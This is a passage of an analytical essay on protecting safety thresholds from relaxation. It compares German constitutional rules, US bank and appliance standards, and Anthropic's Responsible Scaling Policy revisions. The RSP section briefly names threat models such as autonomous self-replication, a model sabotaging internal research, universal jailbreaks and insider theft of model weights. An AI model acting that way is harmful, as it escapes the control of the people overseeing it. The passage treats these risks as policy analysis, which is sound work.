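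Germans elected a new Bundestag on 23 February 2025. The Christian Democrats under Friedrich Merz, the Social Democrats and the Greens together won 413 of its 630 seats, seven short of two thirds. In the outgoing Bundestag the same parties held 520 of 733 seats, above the 489 they needed. On 18 March, a week before the new Bundestag first met, the old one voted 512 to 206 to loosen the debt brake. The Bundesrat agreed three days later with 53 of its 69 votes.

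The amendment exempts defence and related security spending above 1% of GDP from the limit, with no upper bound. It lets the states together borrow up to 0.35% of GDP a year, and it creates a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate protection outside the limit.

Its supporters argued that it was both lawful and urgent. Under the Basic Law, a Bundestag keeps its full powers until the next one meets, and the Federal Constitutional Court refused urgent requests to stop the session. The United States had just suspended military aid to Ukraine, so Germany had new reason to doubt American protection and to rearm quickly. Waiting for the next Bundestag would have meant bargaining with the far-right AfD, or with the Left, which favoured loosening the debt brake but opposed rearmament.

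Opponents answered that voters had chosen a parliament without this majority, and that the old parliament was using its last week to get around their choice. Some of the members voting had lost their seats and would never face voters over the decision. Merz had campaigned for keeping the debt brake. The urgency argument was also weaker for infrastructure, since people had complained for years about Germany's neglected railways and bridges.

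The government could justify the defence change by pointing to something it had learned since the election, but it mostly lacked that excuse for the infrastructure fund. Still, the two-thirds rule was a stronger constraint in Germany than in Hungary. Merz needed the Greens, who held out for several days and won €100 billion for climate measures and a wider definition of security spending. He also needed state governments of different parties in the Bundesrat. The rule forced the governing parties to bargain, but they could still choose which parliament to bargain in.

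A ban on amendments between an election and the first meeting of the new parliament would close that gap. With such a ban in 2025, the Left might have blocked the defence exemption for a long time, which people who think Germany had to rearm will see as a serious drawback.

### Clauses that no majority may amend, and tiers

The Basic Law also contains a limit that the March majority could not have loosened even with every vote in both chambers. Article 79(3), often called the eternity clause, forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' participation in legislation, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. Its drafters wrote it in 1949, mindful that the Weimar Republic had been destroyed by legal means.

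The clause doesn't list itself among the things it protects. A two-thirds majority that read it literally could therefore try the Hungarian manoeuvre, deleting the clause first and then the principle. Most German constitutional lawyers reject this because the ban would be pointless if any two-thirds majority could delete it, and the Constitutional Court would probably agree. The court has never struck down an amendment under the clause, but it does review amendments against it. The Hungarian court has lacked this kind of power since 2013. Even so, the Basic Law allows the German people to replace it with a new constitution.

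Albert (2021) argues in *America's Amoral Constitution* that the American constitution, by contrast, allows any of its rules to be amended as long as the change follows the required procedure.

An unamendable clause suits a principle such as human dignity better than a number that needs regular adjustment. The right deficit limit depends on interest rates and wars, and a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as AI technology changes. If Germany had put its structural deficit limit of 0.35% of GDP in the eternity clause, the only legal ways to borrow more in 2025 would have been a new constitution or a lenient court interpretation of "deficit".

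Tiered entrenchment, in which different parts of one document need different majorities to amend, falls between making a clause unamendable and applying a single rule to everything. Rosalind Dixon and David Landau analysed it in *Tiered Constitutional Design* (2018). South Africa has three main tiers. Most provisions need two thirds of the National Assembly, the bill of rights also needs six of the nine provinces, and the founding values need the 75% described above. Dixon and Landau argue that tiers can keep most of a constitution flexible while making it harder for a would-be autocrat to dismantle the parts that protect democracy.

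Tiers create problems too. Whoever drafts the document may put favourite policies on the top level, as Fidesz did with family policy. People will also fight over which level a proposal falls under, because changing a definition at the bottom can make a principle at the top ineffective. The levels also have to differ in practice. In Hungary, changing the constitution takes two thirds of all members and changing a cardinal law takes two thirds of those present, so one disciplined party with 133 seats can change either.

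The difference between those two counts matters mostly when members are absent. If Fidesz's 52 members boycott a session and the other 147 attend, a constitutional amendment still needs 133 votes, but a cardinal law needs only 98, so the boycott makes the law easier to pass. A board whose rule counts only the directors present has the same weakness, and its chair can exploit it by scheduling a meeting when the sceptics are travelling.

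### The arithmetic of a board vote

A small model shows what a supermajority can be expected to do inside a company. Suppose a board has seven directors, each director favours a proposed relaxation with probability 0.6, and they make up their minds independently. The probability that exactly *k* of them vote for it is

$$P(k) = \binom{7}{k}\, 0.6^{k}\, 0.4^{7-k}$$

and the probability that the proposal passes is the sum of these terms from the required number of votes up to seven. For a five-vote rule, that means adding the chances of exactly five votes (0.261), six (0.131) and seven (0.028), which gives 0.42.

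| Votes needed | Passes in one attempt | Passes at least once in four attempts | Four attempts, with a second body that agrees half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 5 of 7 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 6 of 7 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 7 of 7 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

Raising the requirement from four votes to six cuts a proposal's chance of passing in a single vote from 0.71 to 0.16. But management can resubmit a rejected proposal. If it tries four times under the five-vote rule and the directors decide afresh each time, the chance that all four attempts fail is 0.58⁴, or about 0.11. The chance of success so rises from 0.42 to 0.89, which is higher than the 0.71 for a single attempt under simple majority. A limit on how often anyone may resubmit a rejected relaxation is therefore worth about as much as the extra votes.

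The second body in the last column votes independently of the board and agrees half the time. Under the five-vote rule, it halves the chance that any single attempt succeeds, from 0.42 to 0.21. The chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds falls proportionally less, from 0.89 to 0.61, because the second body also gets four chances to agree.

Everything so far assumes that the directors decide independently, but directors who owe their seats to one chief executive may not. If all seven always vote alike, the proposal passes with probability 0.6 whether the rule requires four votes or seven. This is roughly what happened in Hungary, where 263 members under one party's discipline counted towards the supermajority as if each had decided independently.

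Most boards probably lie somewhere in between. Suppose that half the time the directors all follow the chief executive, who favours the relaxation with probability 0.6, and the other half they vote independently. Raising the requirement from four votes to six then lowers the chance of passage from 0.66 to 0.38. That reduction is still useful, but it is only about half as large as in the independent model.

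Appointments can also weaken the five-vote rule without changing its text. If the chief executive replaces one of the seven board members with somebody certain to vote yes, the proposal needs only four votes from the other six, and its chance of passing rises from 0.42 to 0.54. A second such replacement raises it to 0.68, close to the 0.71 it would have under a simple majority on the original board.

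All these probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has measured how often directors at AI companies favour relaxing a threshold. The figures for repeated attempts overstate the risk if directors stick to their views, since a board that has refused for good reasons may refuse three more times. They understate the risk if each request is slightly smaller than the last, or if a rival's launch has changed a few directors' minds between attempts.

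### The democratic objection

In *Counting the Many* (2014), the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg objects that supermajority rules favour the status quo. Under a five-of-seven rule, three directors who want to keep the present text defeat four who want to change it, so a vote for the status quo counts for more than a vote against it. In a democracy, this conflicts with treating citizens as equals in judgement. The rule also gives a veto to any large enough minority, including a privileged one that profits from existing arrangements, although defenders usually say that it protects vulnerable minorities. Schwartzberg would keep majority rule but add delays and repeated votes that make a majority reconsider.

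Magyar's government made a similar complaint about the cardinal laws. It officially argued that they needlessly restrict democratic majorities that fall short of two thirds, as Molnár (2026) reports in *Orbán meg akarta kötni a következő tíz kormány kezét*. The German debt brake had a comparable effect for years, because a third of either chamber could keep the limit in place whatever the majority thought the country needed to build.

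The reply is strongest where the people voting on a rule are not the people it protects. An AI company's directors are not a people governing themselves, and nobody owes them equal influence over a risk that falls mostly on outsiders. Those outsiders have no vote on the board, so they lose nothing when a rule makes it harder for the directors to reach a decision. The objection remains much stronger against a legislature, where a supermajority rule lets the representatives of some citizens block those of a larger number.

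But even on a board, a supermajority rule also makes tightening harder. Suppose each director favours a costly tightening with probability 0.4. It would pass with probability 0.29 under a simple majority, but only 0.10 under the five-vote rule.

An asymmetric rule avoids most of this by requiring five votes to relax a threshold but only four to tighten it. Favouring caution over the status quo needs its own justification, and there is a good one for risks that could be irreversible. An overly strict threshold costs money until someone corrects it, but an overly loose one may allow harm that no later vote can repair. Schwartzberg's objection still applies to thresholds that were badly set from the start, since three directors could keep a useless test in place indefinitely. The asymmetry also gives management a reason to describe every relaxation as a clarification or a tightening, so someone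 else has to decide which it is.

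## Bank supervision and appliance efficiency: two American thresholds under industry pressure

In 2018, after lobbying by banks, the US Congress passed an ordinary law raising the threshold at which a bank automatically comes under strict federal supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. In 2002 the Energy Department tried to lower an efficiency standard for air conditioners, also at an industry's request, but a federal court stopped it. The main difference was a sentence Congress had added to the energy law in 1987, which lets the department tighten a standard but not relax it. The same law lets outsiders enforce that ban in court.

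### Banks and the $50 billion threshold

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after the financial crisis. It required the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, to supervise bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets more strictly than smaller ones. These companies had to hold more capital to absorb losses, keep more assets they could sell quickly, and plan for their own orderly failure. They also went through regular stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a severe recession.

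Congress had a reason to set the threshold low, because if only the largest banks were above it, investors might assume that the government would rescue them. Kini (2015), a lawyer, told a House committee that the Senate report on the bill described standards that rose gradually with a bank's size, to avoid marking any bank as "systemically significant".

Regional banks also had a fair complaint about the low threshold, because a bank with $50 billion in assets was about a fiftieth of the size of JPMorgan Chase. At a Senate hearing in 2015, the committee's chairman, Richard Shelby, called the number "arbitrary", according to *Senate Banking on Systemic Importance of U.S. BHCs*, a summary by the trade association SIFMA. The same year Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), asked senators to raise the threshold. His bank served technology start-ups and was approaching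 $50 billion in assets. He said that SVB posed no systemic risk and that the rules would "stifle our ability to provide credit" (Fortune, 2023). Mother Jones (2023) puts the lobbying effort that followed at half a million dollars.

The Fed could not raise the threshold for capital, liquidity or stress tests by itself, so the banks needed Congress to do it. In May 2018 the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act raised it to $250 billion. Banks below $100 billion left the stricter regime immediately. Those between $100 billion and $250 billion were to leave it 18 months later, but the Fed could keep any requirement it judged necessary for safety.

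The Senate passed the bill by 67 votes to 31, with 17 members of the Democratic caucus in favour, and the House passed it by 258 to 159. On those votes, the bill would have met a two-thirds requirement in the Senate but fallen 20 votes short in the House. A supermajority gives weak protection when the beneficiaries of a relaxation are spread across the country. Many states had a regional bank that would gain from the bill, so senators of both parties had a constituent asking for it.

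The Fed then used its discretion mostly to relax the rules. Testimony to the Senate Banking Committee (2023) quotes an official who took the new law to mean that Congress "wants to see action" on the rules for banks above $100 billion. In October 2019 the Fed's board voted four to one to sort large banks into categories based on size and a few signs of risk, such as heavy short-term borrowing. Banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets and little such borrowing no longer had to meet the liquidity coverage ratio, which requires banks to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The Fed also began stress-testing these banks every two years instead of every year.

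KQED, citing the Fed's later review, reports that supervisors became less assertive in the same period. This change in their habits required no vote, while the 2018 law needed approval from both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, and the 2019 rule needed three votes on a five-member board.

### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

SVB had just passed $50 billion in assets when the 2018 law took effect. By early 2022 it held $220 billion. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it disclosed a loss of $1.8 billion on bond sales. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and were set to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, when regulators closed the bank.

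Seven weeks later the Fed published a review of its own supervision, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The Federal Reserve's summary (2023) lists the bank's own board and managers first among the causes, followed by supervisors, who did not fully see how vulnerable the bank had become and did not do enough to make it fix the problems they did find. The last of the four findings, reproduced in American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed*, is that the Fed's relaxation in response to the 2018 law, together with the softer supervisory stance, impeded effective supervision.

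The review found that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made SVB more resilient (quoted in Reg Report, *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023). Its best evidence was a Fed staff estimate that under the earlier rules SVB would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. Under the relaxed rules, the Fed would not have run its first stress test of the bank until 2024, three years after SVB passed $100 billion in assets.

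There are good reasons to doubt that the old rules would have been enough. The liquidity rule prepares a bank for a month of financial stress, but SVB's customers tried to withdraw about 85% of its deposits in two days. The Fed's 2022 stress test assumed a deep recession with interest rates near zero, whereas SVB failed because rates rose. Most of the bank's paper losses were on bonds it had classed as held to maturity, and neither the old nor the new rules deducted such losses from capital.

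Barr was also not a neutral judge of the relaxation. He had helped write Dodd-Frank as a Treasury official, had testified at the hearing where Shelby criticised the threshold, and had succeeded Randal Quarles, who oversaw the 2019 changes. The Fed's inspector general examined the failure separately and was harder on the supervisory staff. Davis Polk, a law firm with many bank clients, points out that the inspector general did not blame the relaxed rules for weaker supervision, except during the period when SVB held between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. That exception is awkward for defenders of the 2018 law, because Congress had released banks of that size outright.

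Of all the changes, the loss of the liquidity rule is the most likely to have mattered. Under that rule, a shortfall in December would have required SVB to report the problem and start fixing it about three months before the run. Its managers may not have fixed it in time, since they had left 31 supervisory warnings unresolved when the bank failed. The relaxation probably removed a chance to catch the problem early, but one bank failure is too little evidence to conclude much more.

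### The bank thresholds in 2026

The failure at first led regulators to seek tighter rules. Barr announced that the Fed would revisit the rules for all banks above $100 billion, including those on stress tests and liquidity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed Seeks Stronger Bank Rules While Detailing Oversight Lapses* (2023). That July, regulators proposed rules that would have raised capital requirements for the affected banks by an estimated 16%, but they never adopted that version.

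By 2026 the Fed was moving the other way under Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman. In June banks were hoping that regulators would tie the thresholds to economic growth (Bautzer, 2026, *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman*). An update could ease requirements for six banks, with American Express and Deutsche Bank's American arm among those gaining most (Walker, 2026, *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks*). In September Senator Katie Britt took up the same idea in a bill to index bank thresholds (Williams, 2026, *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill*). In October the Fed was planning to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*).

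At the start of December these were still plans, and the $100 billion and $250 billion thresholds from 2018 were still law. Bowman told Congress that the Fed was developing a proposal to adjust the fixed-dollar thresholds in its own regulations every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). She argued that a fixed dollar threshold becomes more burdensome as prices rise and the economy grows, even if a bank's relative size and risk stay the same.

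This argument about drift is sound, but growth can account for only about $19 billion of the $200 billion increase. The American economy grew by about 37% in dollar terms between 2010 and 2018, so a $50 billion threshold that kept pace would have reached about $69 billion. Congress raised it to $250 billion, so it needed some other reason for the remaining increase of roughly $181 billion.

The starting point matters just as much for an index adopted now. If the original $50 billion threshold had grown with the economy since 2010, it would have reached about $100 billion in 2025. The same formula applied to the 2018 threshold of $250 billion gives about $370 billion. Indexing from 2010 restores the level of protection that Congress chose after the crisis, while indexing from 2018 makes that year's relaxation permanent. An indexing rule should therefore state its base year and the reason for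 it, or a relaxation can pass as a routine update.

### A clause that allows only tightening

American appliance standards began with the 1973 oil embargo. A 1975 law relied first on labels showing each appliance's energy use, and in 1978 Congress told the new Energy Department to set mandatory standards. The department missed several deadlines and then decided in 1983 not to set standards for the nine priority products. A court rejected that decision in 1985.

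In 1987 Congress adopted a compromise between the appliance industry and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group. It wrote the first standards into the law itself and required the department to review them on a schedule. Manufacturers gained uniform national rules in place of a growing patchwork of state ones. The law also acquired an anti-backsliding clause, a provision that allows a standard to be tightened but not relaxed. Under it, the energy secretary may not issue an amended standard that "decreases the minimum required energy efficiency" of a product or raises its permitted energy use. (The EU AI Act has no-lowering clauses of its own.)

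The main test of the clause was over central air conditioners. Regulators rate them by SEER, the cooling a unit delivers over a season divided by the electricity it uses. The 1987 law set the minimum at 10 for most units. In January 2001, in the last days of the Clinton administration, the department raised it to 13 and gave manufacturers until 2006 to comply. A unit rated 13 uses 23% less electricity than one rated 10 for the same cooling.

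The Bush administration and the manufacturers' association, ARI, wanted a standard of 12. The department first postponed the rule's effective date by two months, then suspended it indefinitely, both times without asking for public comment. In May 2002 it replaced the standard of 13 with one of 12. It also defined "minimum required energy efficiency", the phrase in the clause, so that a new standard did not count until an effective date chosen by the department had passed or the department had finished any reconsideration of the standard, whichever came later.

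NRDC, two consumer groups and the attorneys general of ten states sued. A federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, held in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004) that the clause protects a standard from the day the department publishes it. The replacement standard of 12 was therefore invalid, even though it was stricter than the one manufacturers had to meet at the time.

The judges rejected the department's definition because the department controlled both events it named. The department could have postponed the clause's protection forever by starting one reconsideration after another. It had also claimed good cause for skipping public comment on the first delay because the effective date was only weeks away. The court replied that "an emergency of DOE's own making" was no excuse, and that the only imminent consequence was a limit on the department's own discretion.

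A laboratory could do the same. It could publish a strict threshold, call it provisional until an internal review ends, and keep the review open until the model it wants to release is finished. It could also treat its own launch date as an emergency that leaves no time for consultation. The ruling suggests starting the threshold's protection against being relaxed at an event the laboratory cannot later postpone, such as publication.

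The energy law also gives anyone "adversely affected" by a standard 60 days to ask an appeals court to review it, and lets citizens sue when the department misses a deadline. Without those rights, the department would have been left to enforce the clause against itself. The case still took about two and a half years from the first petitions to the ruling. That was fast enough for air conditioners, because the standard would not apply until 2006, but an AI laboratory could release several generations of models in the same time. A court hearing a challenge to a relaxed AI threshold would therefore need the power to suspend the change until it ruled.

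Courts have enforced a somewhat different clause in air pollution law. The Clean Air Act's anti-backsliding provision lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relax an air quality standard, but areas that have not yet met the old standard must keep controls at least as strict as before. When the EPA replaced a limit on ozone measured over one hour with one measured over eight, it also changed the duties of areas that had missed the old limit. The D.C. Circuit (2009) held that the agency had arbitrarily removed one safeguard and violated the provision. The provision is a useful model for capability tests, which developers have to replace often, because a new test can change the threshold without reducing the safeguards required for models that had already failed the old one.

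### What the clause costs when a standard is wrong

ARI had a serious argument against the 13 SEER standard. Supply House Times' *Air conditioner standard set at 13 SEER* reports ARI's claim that in too many states the energy savings would not cover the higher price of the units. ARI argued that owners would then keep old, inefficient machines running, and that some poor or elderly people might go without cooling. Consumer advocates disagreed, and a Massachusetts union of public housing tenants joined the case against the lower standard.

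Both sides could be right in different places. Suppose a stricter standard adds $300 to the price of a unit that lasts 15 years. In Texas it saves the owner $40 a year and pays for itself in seven and a half years. In Maine, where people run the unit for only a few weeks a year, it saves $10 a year, so the owner has lost $150 by the time the unit wears out. Even if the department discovers that it overestimated the savings everywhere, it cannot legally lower the standard. Congress dealt with part of the problem in 2007 by letting the department set stricter standards for air conditioners in hot regions than in cool ones, but the department still could not lower the existing national minimum.

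In the 2004 case, the department complained that under this reading a manufacturer's only remedy for an excessive standard would be appeals court review. The judges answered that Congress had intended this. The remedy does work for some mistakes. *Court nixes Biden-era efficiency rule for cooking appliances* (Farah, 2026) reported that in August 2026 a three-judge panel ordered the department to reconsider its 2024 rule for ovens, stoves and cooktops.

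But a challenger has only 60 days to file, and many mistakes take years to show. A standard that was reasonable when it was set can prove wrong later because electricity becomes cheaper or a new component turns out to be unreliable. The clause then keeps the standard in force until Congress acts. It can also lead regulators to set weak standards in the first place, because they cannot later relax one that proves too strict. Both problems would be worse for AI thresholds, because developers and regulators know much less about the risks of a new model than engineers know about a compressor.

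### Ways around the clause since 2025

The first Trump administration had already found that definitions were easier to change than standards. Federal law limits a showerhead to 2.5 gallons of water a minute. In 2020 the department decided that each nozzle of a shower fixture counted as a separate showerhead, so a fixture with four nozzles could use 10 gallons a minute. The Biden administration reversed this, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered the department to repeal the stricter definition. In 2019 the department had also narrowed the definition of the light bulbs that a standard covered, which led to a similar dispute. States opposing that change relied on the 2004 ruling throughout the *GSL Definition State Brief*.

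In May 2025 the department went further and proposed to rescind or weaken standards for more than a dozen products. Efficiency advocates replied that the anti-backsliding clause forbids this.

In July 2026 the Department of Energy proposed to rewrite its Process Rule, the procedure it follows when it sets standards. The proposal avoids the clause by focusing on future standards. In *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026), the department promised to preserve consumer choice and lower costs. *DOE proposes updates to process rule for energy efficiency standards* (Tamborrino, 2026) reports that the change would revive a rule from Trump's first term that the Biden administration had reversed. Under that earlier rule, the department could set a new standard only if it would save more than a fixed amount of energy. *DOE wants to ‘permanently end’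 appliance efficiency requirements* (Walton, 2026) quotes a consumer advocate who called the new proposal an "obstacle course of restrictions".

None of this would lower an existing standard, so the clause does not obviously apply. But if technology improves and the standard stays the same, the public loses savings that a review would have captured. An anti-backsliding clause does not prevent this kind of drift. The 1987 law relies on review deadlines and citizen suits to prevent it, and these have worked less well than the clause. The air-conditioner standard due by January 1994, for example, appeared seven years late.

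The manufacturers' reaction was more mixed than in 2001. They welcomed a more predictable process but said the changes should not "apply retroactively to standards already finalized" (Walton, 2026, *Stakeholders square off over proposed DOE appliance program changes*). A company that has rebuilt its factories to meet a standard can lose money if the government then lets rivals sell cheaper, less efficient products, so once an industry has paid to comply, some of its members may defend the threshold. The same could happen with AI safeguards that are expensive to build but cheap to run.

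Congress can bypass the clause. Under the Congressional Review Act, simple majorities in both chambers can cancel a recent agency rule with the president's signature, and opponents in the Senate cannot filibuster to require 60 votes. In May 2025 Trump signed resolutions that cancelled new standards for commercial refrigerators, walk-in coolers and freezers, and tankless gas water heaters. The act also forbids an agency to reissue a cancelled rule in substantially the same form unless a new law allows it. This reverses the asymmetry for these products, because the department now needs permission from Congress to restore the cancelled standards.

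### Who could relax, who could sue and who could override

| | Bank threshold | Appliance standard |
|---|---|---|
| Who can relax it | Congress; between $100 billion and $250 billion, also the Fed | Congress; the Energy Department may only tighten |
| Who can challenge a relaxation by the agency | In practice almost nobody outside the industry | Anyone adversely affected, within 60 days |
| What a court can enforce | Mainly procedure, since the law leaves the choice to the Fed | A ban on any lower standard |
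| Who can override the protection | Congress, by ordinary law | Congress, by ordinary law or, soon after a rule appears, by a simple-majority resolution |

Depositors and taxpayers had little chance of stopping the Fed's 2019 rule in court. American courts hear a case only from someone with a concrete injury, and the harm from a weaker liquidity rule was a somewhat higher chance that some bank would fail years later. Even a plaintiff with standing would have had to show that the Fed misused discretion that Congress had deliberately given it. The air-conditioner case was easier on both counts, because a less efficient unit costs its owner money every summer and an efficiency standard of 12 is plainly lower than one of 13.

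Most of the harm that AI thresholds guard against is, like a bank failure, uncertain; it may come late, and nobody can name the victims in advance. For outsiders to enforce an AI threshold, the law would therefore have to name who may sue, such as a state attorney general, and let them sue before an injury occurs. The threshold would also have to be precise enough for a judge to compare the old text with the new, which is easier with a number than with a phrase.

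Neither arrangement bound Congress. The appliance clause worked in 2004 because Congress had written it and the agency that wanted to relax the standard could not override it. It failed in 2025, when Congress itself wanted to relax standards. An AI laboratory's board could delete an anti-backsliding clause from its own framework, so the clause would have to be in a statute, or in a contract with an outside party that has the right to sue.

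## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first safety framework of its kind, in September 2023 and had replaced it eight times by July 2026. Statutes fixed the bank and appliance thresholds, but the RSP is voluntary, and Anthropic both approves a relaxation and gains from it.

The first version sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level paired capabilities with the protections they required. For instance, a model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon needed ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft before release. If the safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities, Anthropic would pause training until they were adequate.

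The first revision came after 13 months. The latest five came between 24 February and 8 July 2026, about one every five weeks. The table sorts the main changes by their effect, regardless of how Anthropic described them. The reasons come from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, and from its online update log.

| Version | Change | Effect | Anthropic's reason |
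|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Regular evaluations every six months instead of three | Relaxation | Three months favoured frequent tests over thorough ones |
| 2.0 | Ability to replicate autonomously no longer triggers stronger safeguards | Relaxation | The level first chosen does not require them |
| 2.0 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Tightening | Progress could outpace the company's ability to evaluate it |
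| 2.1, March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Relaxation | Capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| 2.1 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Tightening | To clarify which capabilities need more than ASL-3 |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Relaxation | Theft by employees adds little to the risks at this level |
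| 3.0, February 2026 | No unconditional commitment to pause | Relaxation | A lone pause could leave the world less safe |
| 3.0 | Regular Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals | Tightening | More transparency, and pressure on the company to do the work |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Explicit freedom to pause in any circumstances | Clarification | Readers found the earlier text unclear |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Trustees approve outside reviewers and can request a review | Tightening | None in the changelog |
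| 3.3, May 2026 | New wording for the advanced weapons threshold | Both | Closer fit to the threat |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower reading of the AI research threshold | Disputed | Only accelerating progress signals the danger it targets |
| 3.4 | Full Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff | Relaxation | Sensitive information in a growing company |
| 3.4 | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | Tightening | The previous report already did this |

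Most of the relaxations concern triggers, safeguards and halts, while most of the tightenings since 2026 require Anthropic to disclose information. Disclosure helps outsiders notice a danger, but it does not prevent a company from releasing the model.

### A late test and the first rewrite

Version 1.0 required tests each time a model's effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. The tests had to give warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model that had just passed could therefore quadruple its effective compute before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 (6/4) below that level.

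Before the 2024 rewrite, Anthropic reviewed its compliance with the policy and found four shortfalls, which it lists in the update log (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished its latest evaluations three days late. It had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without first amending the policy, as the ambiguous text arguably required. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one domain were not designed to provide the sixfold warning. The company judged that each lapse posed minimal risk.

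In three of the four cases, the new version loosened the requirement that Anthropic had missed. It doubled the interval, a large change given that Anthropic had been only three days late. It also replaced the named tests with a general duty to show that a model was far enough from the threshold, and the sixfold buffer with an informal estimate.

By then, a year of testing had shown Anthropic that a tight schedule produced rushed work, and a buffer gives no protection if nobody can measure it reliably. But a company that keeps missing a deadline can also hire more evaluators, and Anthropic did not explain in the log why it moved the deadline instead.

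The change in who chooses the tests may matter more than the change in the interval. Version 2.0 let employees replace a test without amending the policy. Anthropic explained that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. The imaginary laboratory in the first section escaped its threshold through the same kind of change, by revising a trial protocol.

Version 2.0 also relaxed the rule on autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself, obtain money or computing power, and keep running without human help. Under version 1.0, this ability required ASL-3 safeguards. Under version 2.0, it became a "checkpoint" that prompts more evaluation and faster preparation. Anthropic now believed that the ability, at the level first set, did not justify ASL-3, and described the original threshold as a stopgap while it learned more about the threats. This is a legitimate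 kind of correction, but Anthropic gave no evidence for its new belief in the changelog, so outsiders can't check it.

### Eight days before Claude Opus 4

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025. On 22 May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections.

The revision changed a footnote about insiders, meaning employees who might steal a model's weights. The ASL-3 security standard required Anthropic to be able to stop certain attackers, and had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled engineer working for a foreign intelligence service. It now excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated ones, a group that broadly included employees with access to the systems that process the weights.

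Anthropic called the change minor and gave a reason for each danger that ASL-3 covers. For biological and chemical weapons, it worried that many people might use an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak, which defeats the safeguards for everyone, is more likely to lead to this than theft by an employee. For automated AI research, it worried that a model might sabotage work inside the company, which requires no theft.

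In a post that month, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected to the reasoning behind the change and its timing. Greenblatt argued that a stolen model could spread widely even if the thief wanted it for some other purpose. Criminal groups often break into a company by hacking an employee's account, so a company that cannot withstand its own employees may also struggle to withstand outsiders. The change would also make it harder for employees to judge security, because a natural check is to ask how they would steal the weights themselves. Greenblatt also thought that lowering a requirement just before having to meet it defeated the purpose of having a safety policy.

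The timing objection is the stronger one. Anthropic may well have been right about the risk from insiders, but it could have made the same argument in October 2024, when it last rewrote the standard. The changelog lists no new information about insiders since then. Staff may have noticed the mismatch only while preparing for the first ASL-3 release, since people read a rule more closely when they are about to apply it. If the amendment had applied only to the model after Opus 4, nobody would have needed to guess at the motive. Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard for Opus 4, delay its release or admit the gap in public.

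### From an emergency exception to the default

The RSP has always allowed for reckless rivals, but much more generously in each major version.

In version 1.0, Anthropic said it could imagine loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only in consultation with governments and would publish its case as far as possible. Version 2.0 replaced this with a clause under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so created a serious risk for the world. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate, but it no longer had to consult any government before acting. The changelog's list of the most notable changes in version 2.0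 omits this change. OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework in April 2025.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) ended that commitment.

The new policy pairs each capability threshold with two lists of protections, one recommended for the whole industry and one that Anthropic plans to carry out regardless of what others do. At the automated research threshold, for example, the industry list calls for a strong argument that even users backed by the most capable states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. That would probably require the fourth of the five security levels defined by the research institute RAND. Anthropic's own list contains ambitious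 research projects on security, complete logs of its AI development, alignment assessments and published reports. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry list unilaterally.

Anthropic still promises to delay models that cross the automated research threshold in two cases. If it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold its own back until it has a strong safety argument. If it has strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will hold its own back until it can do the same.

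Neither promise covers the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Version 1.0 let Anthropic suspend the rule in an emergency if a rival was reckless, whereas under version 3.0 the rule applies only after Anthropic has concluded that it has no such rival.

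In the rewritten policy, Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 safeguards against basic chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as they are, though it says the details may change. This resembles the anti-backsliding clause in the appliance law, except that Anthropic's board can delete the promise.

### The case for version 3.0

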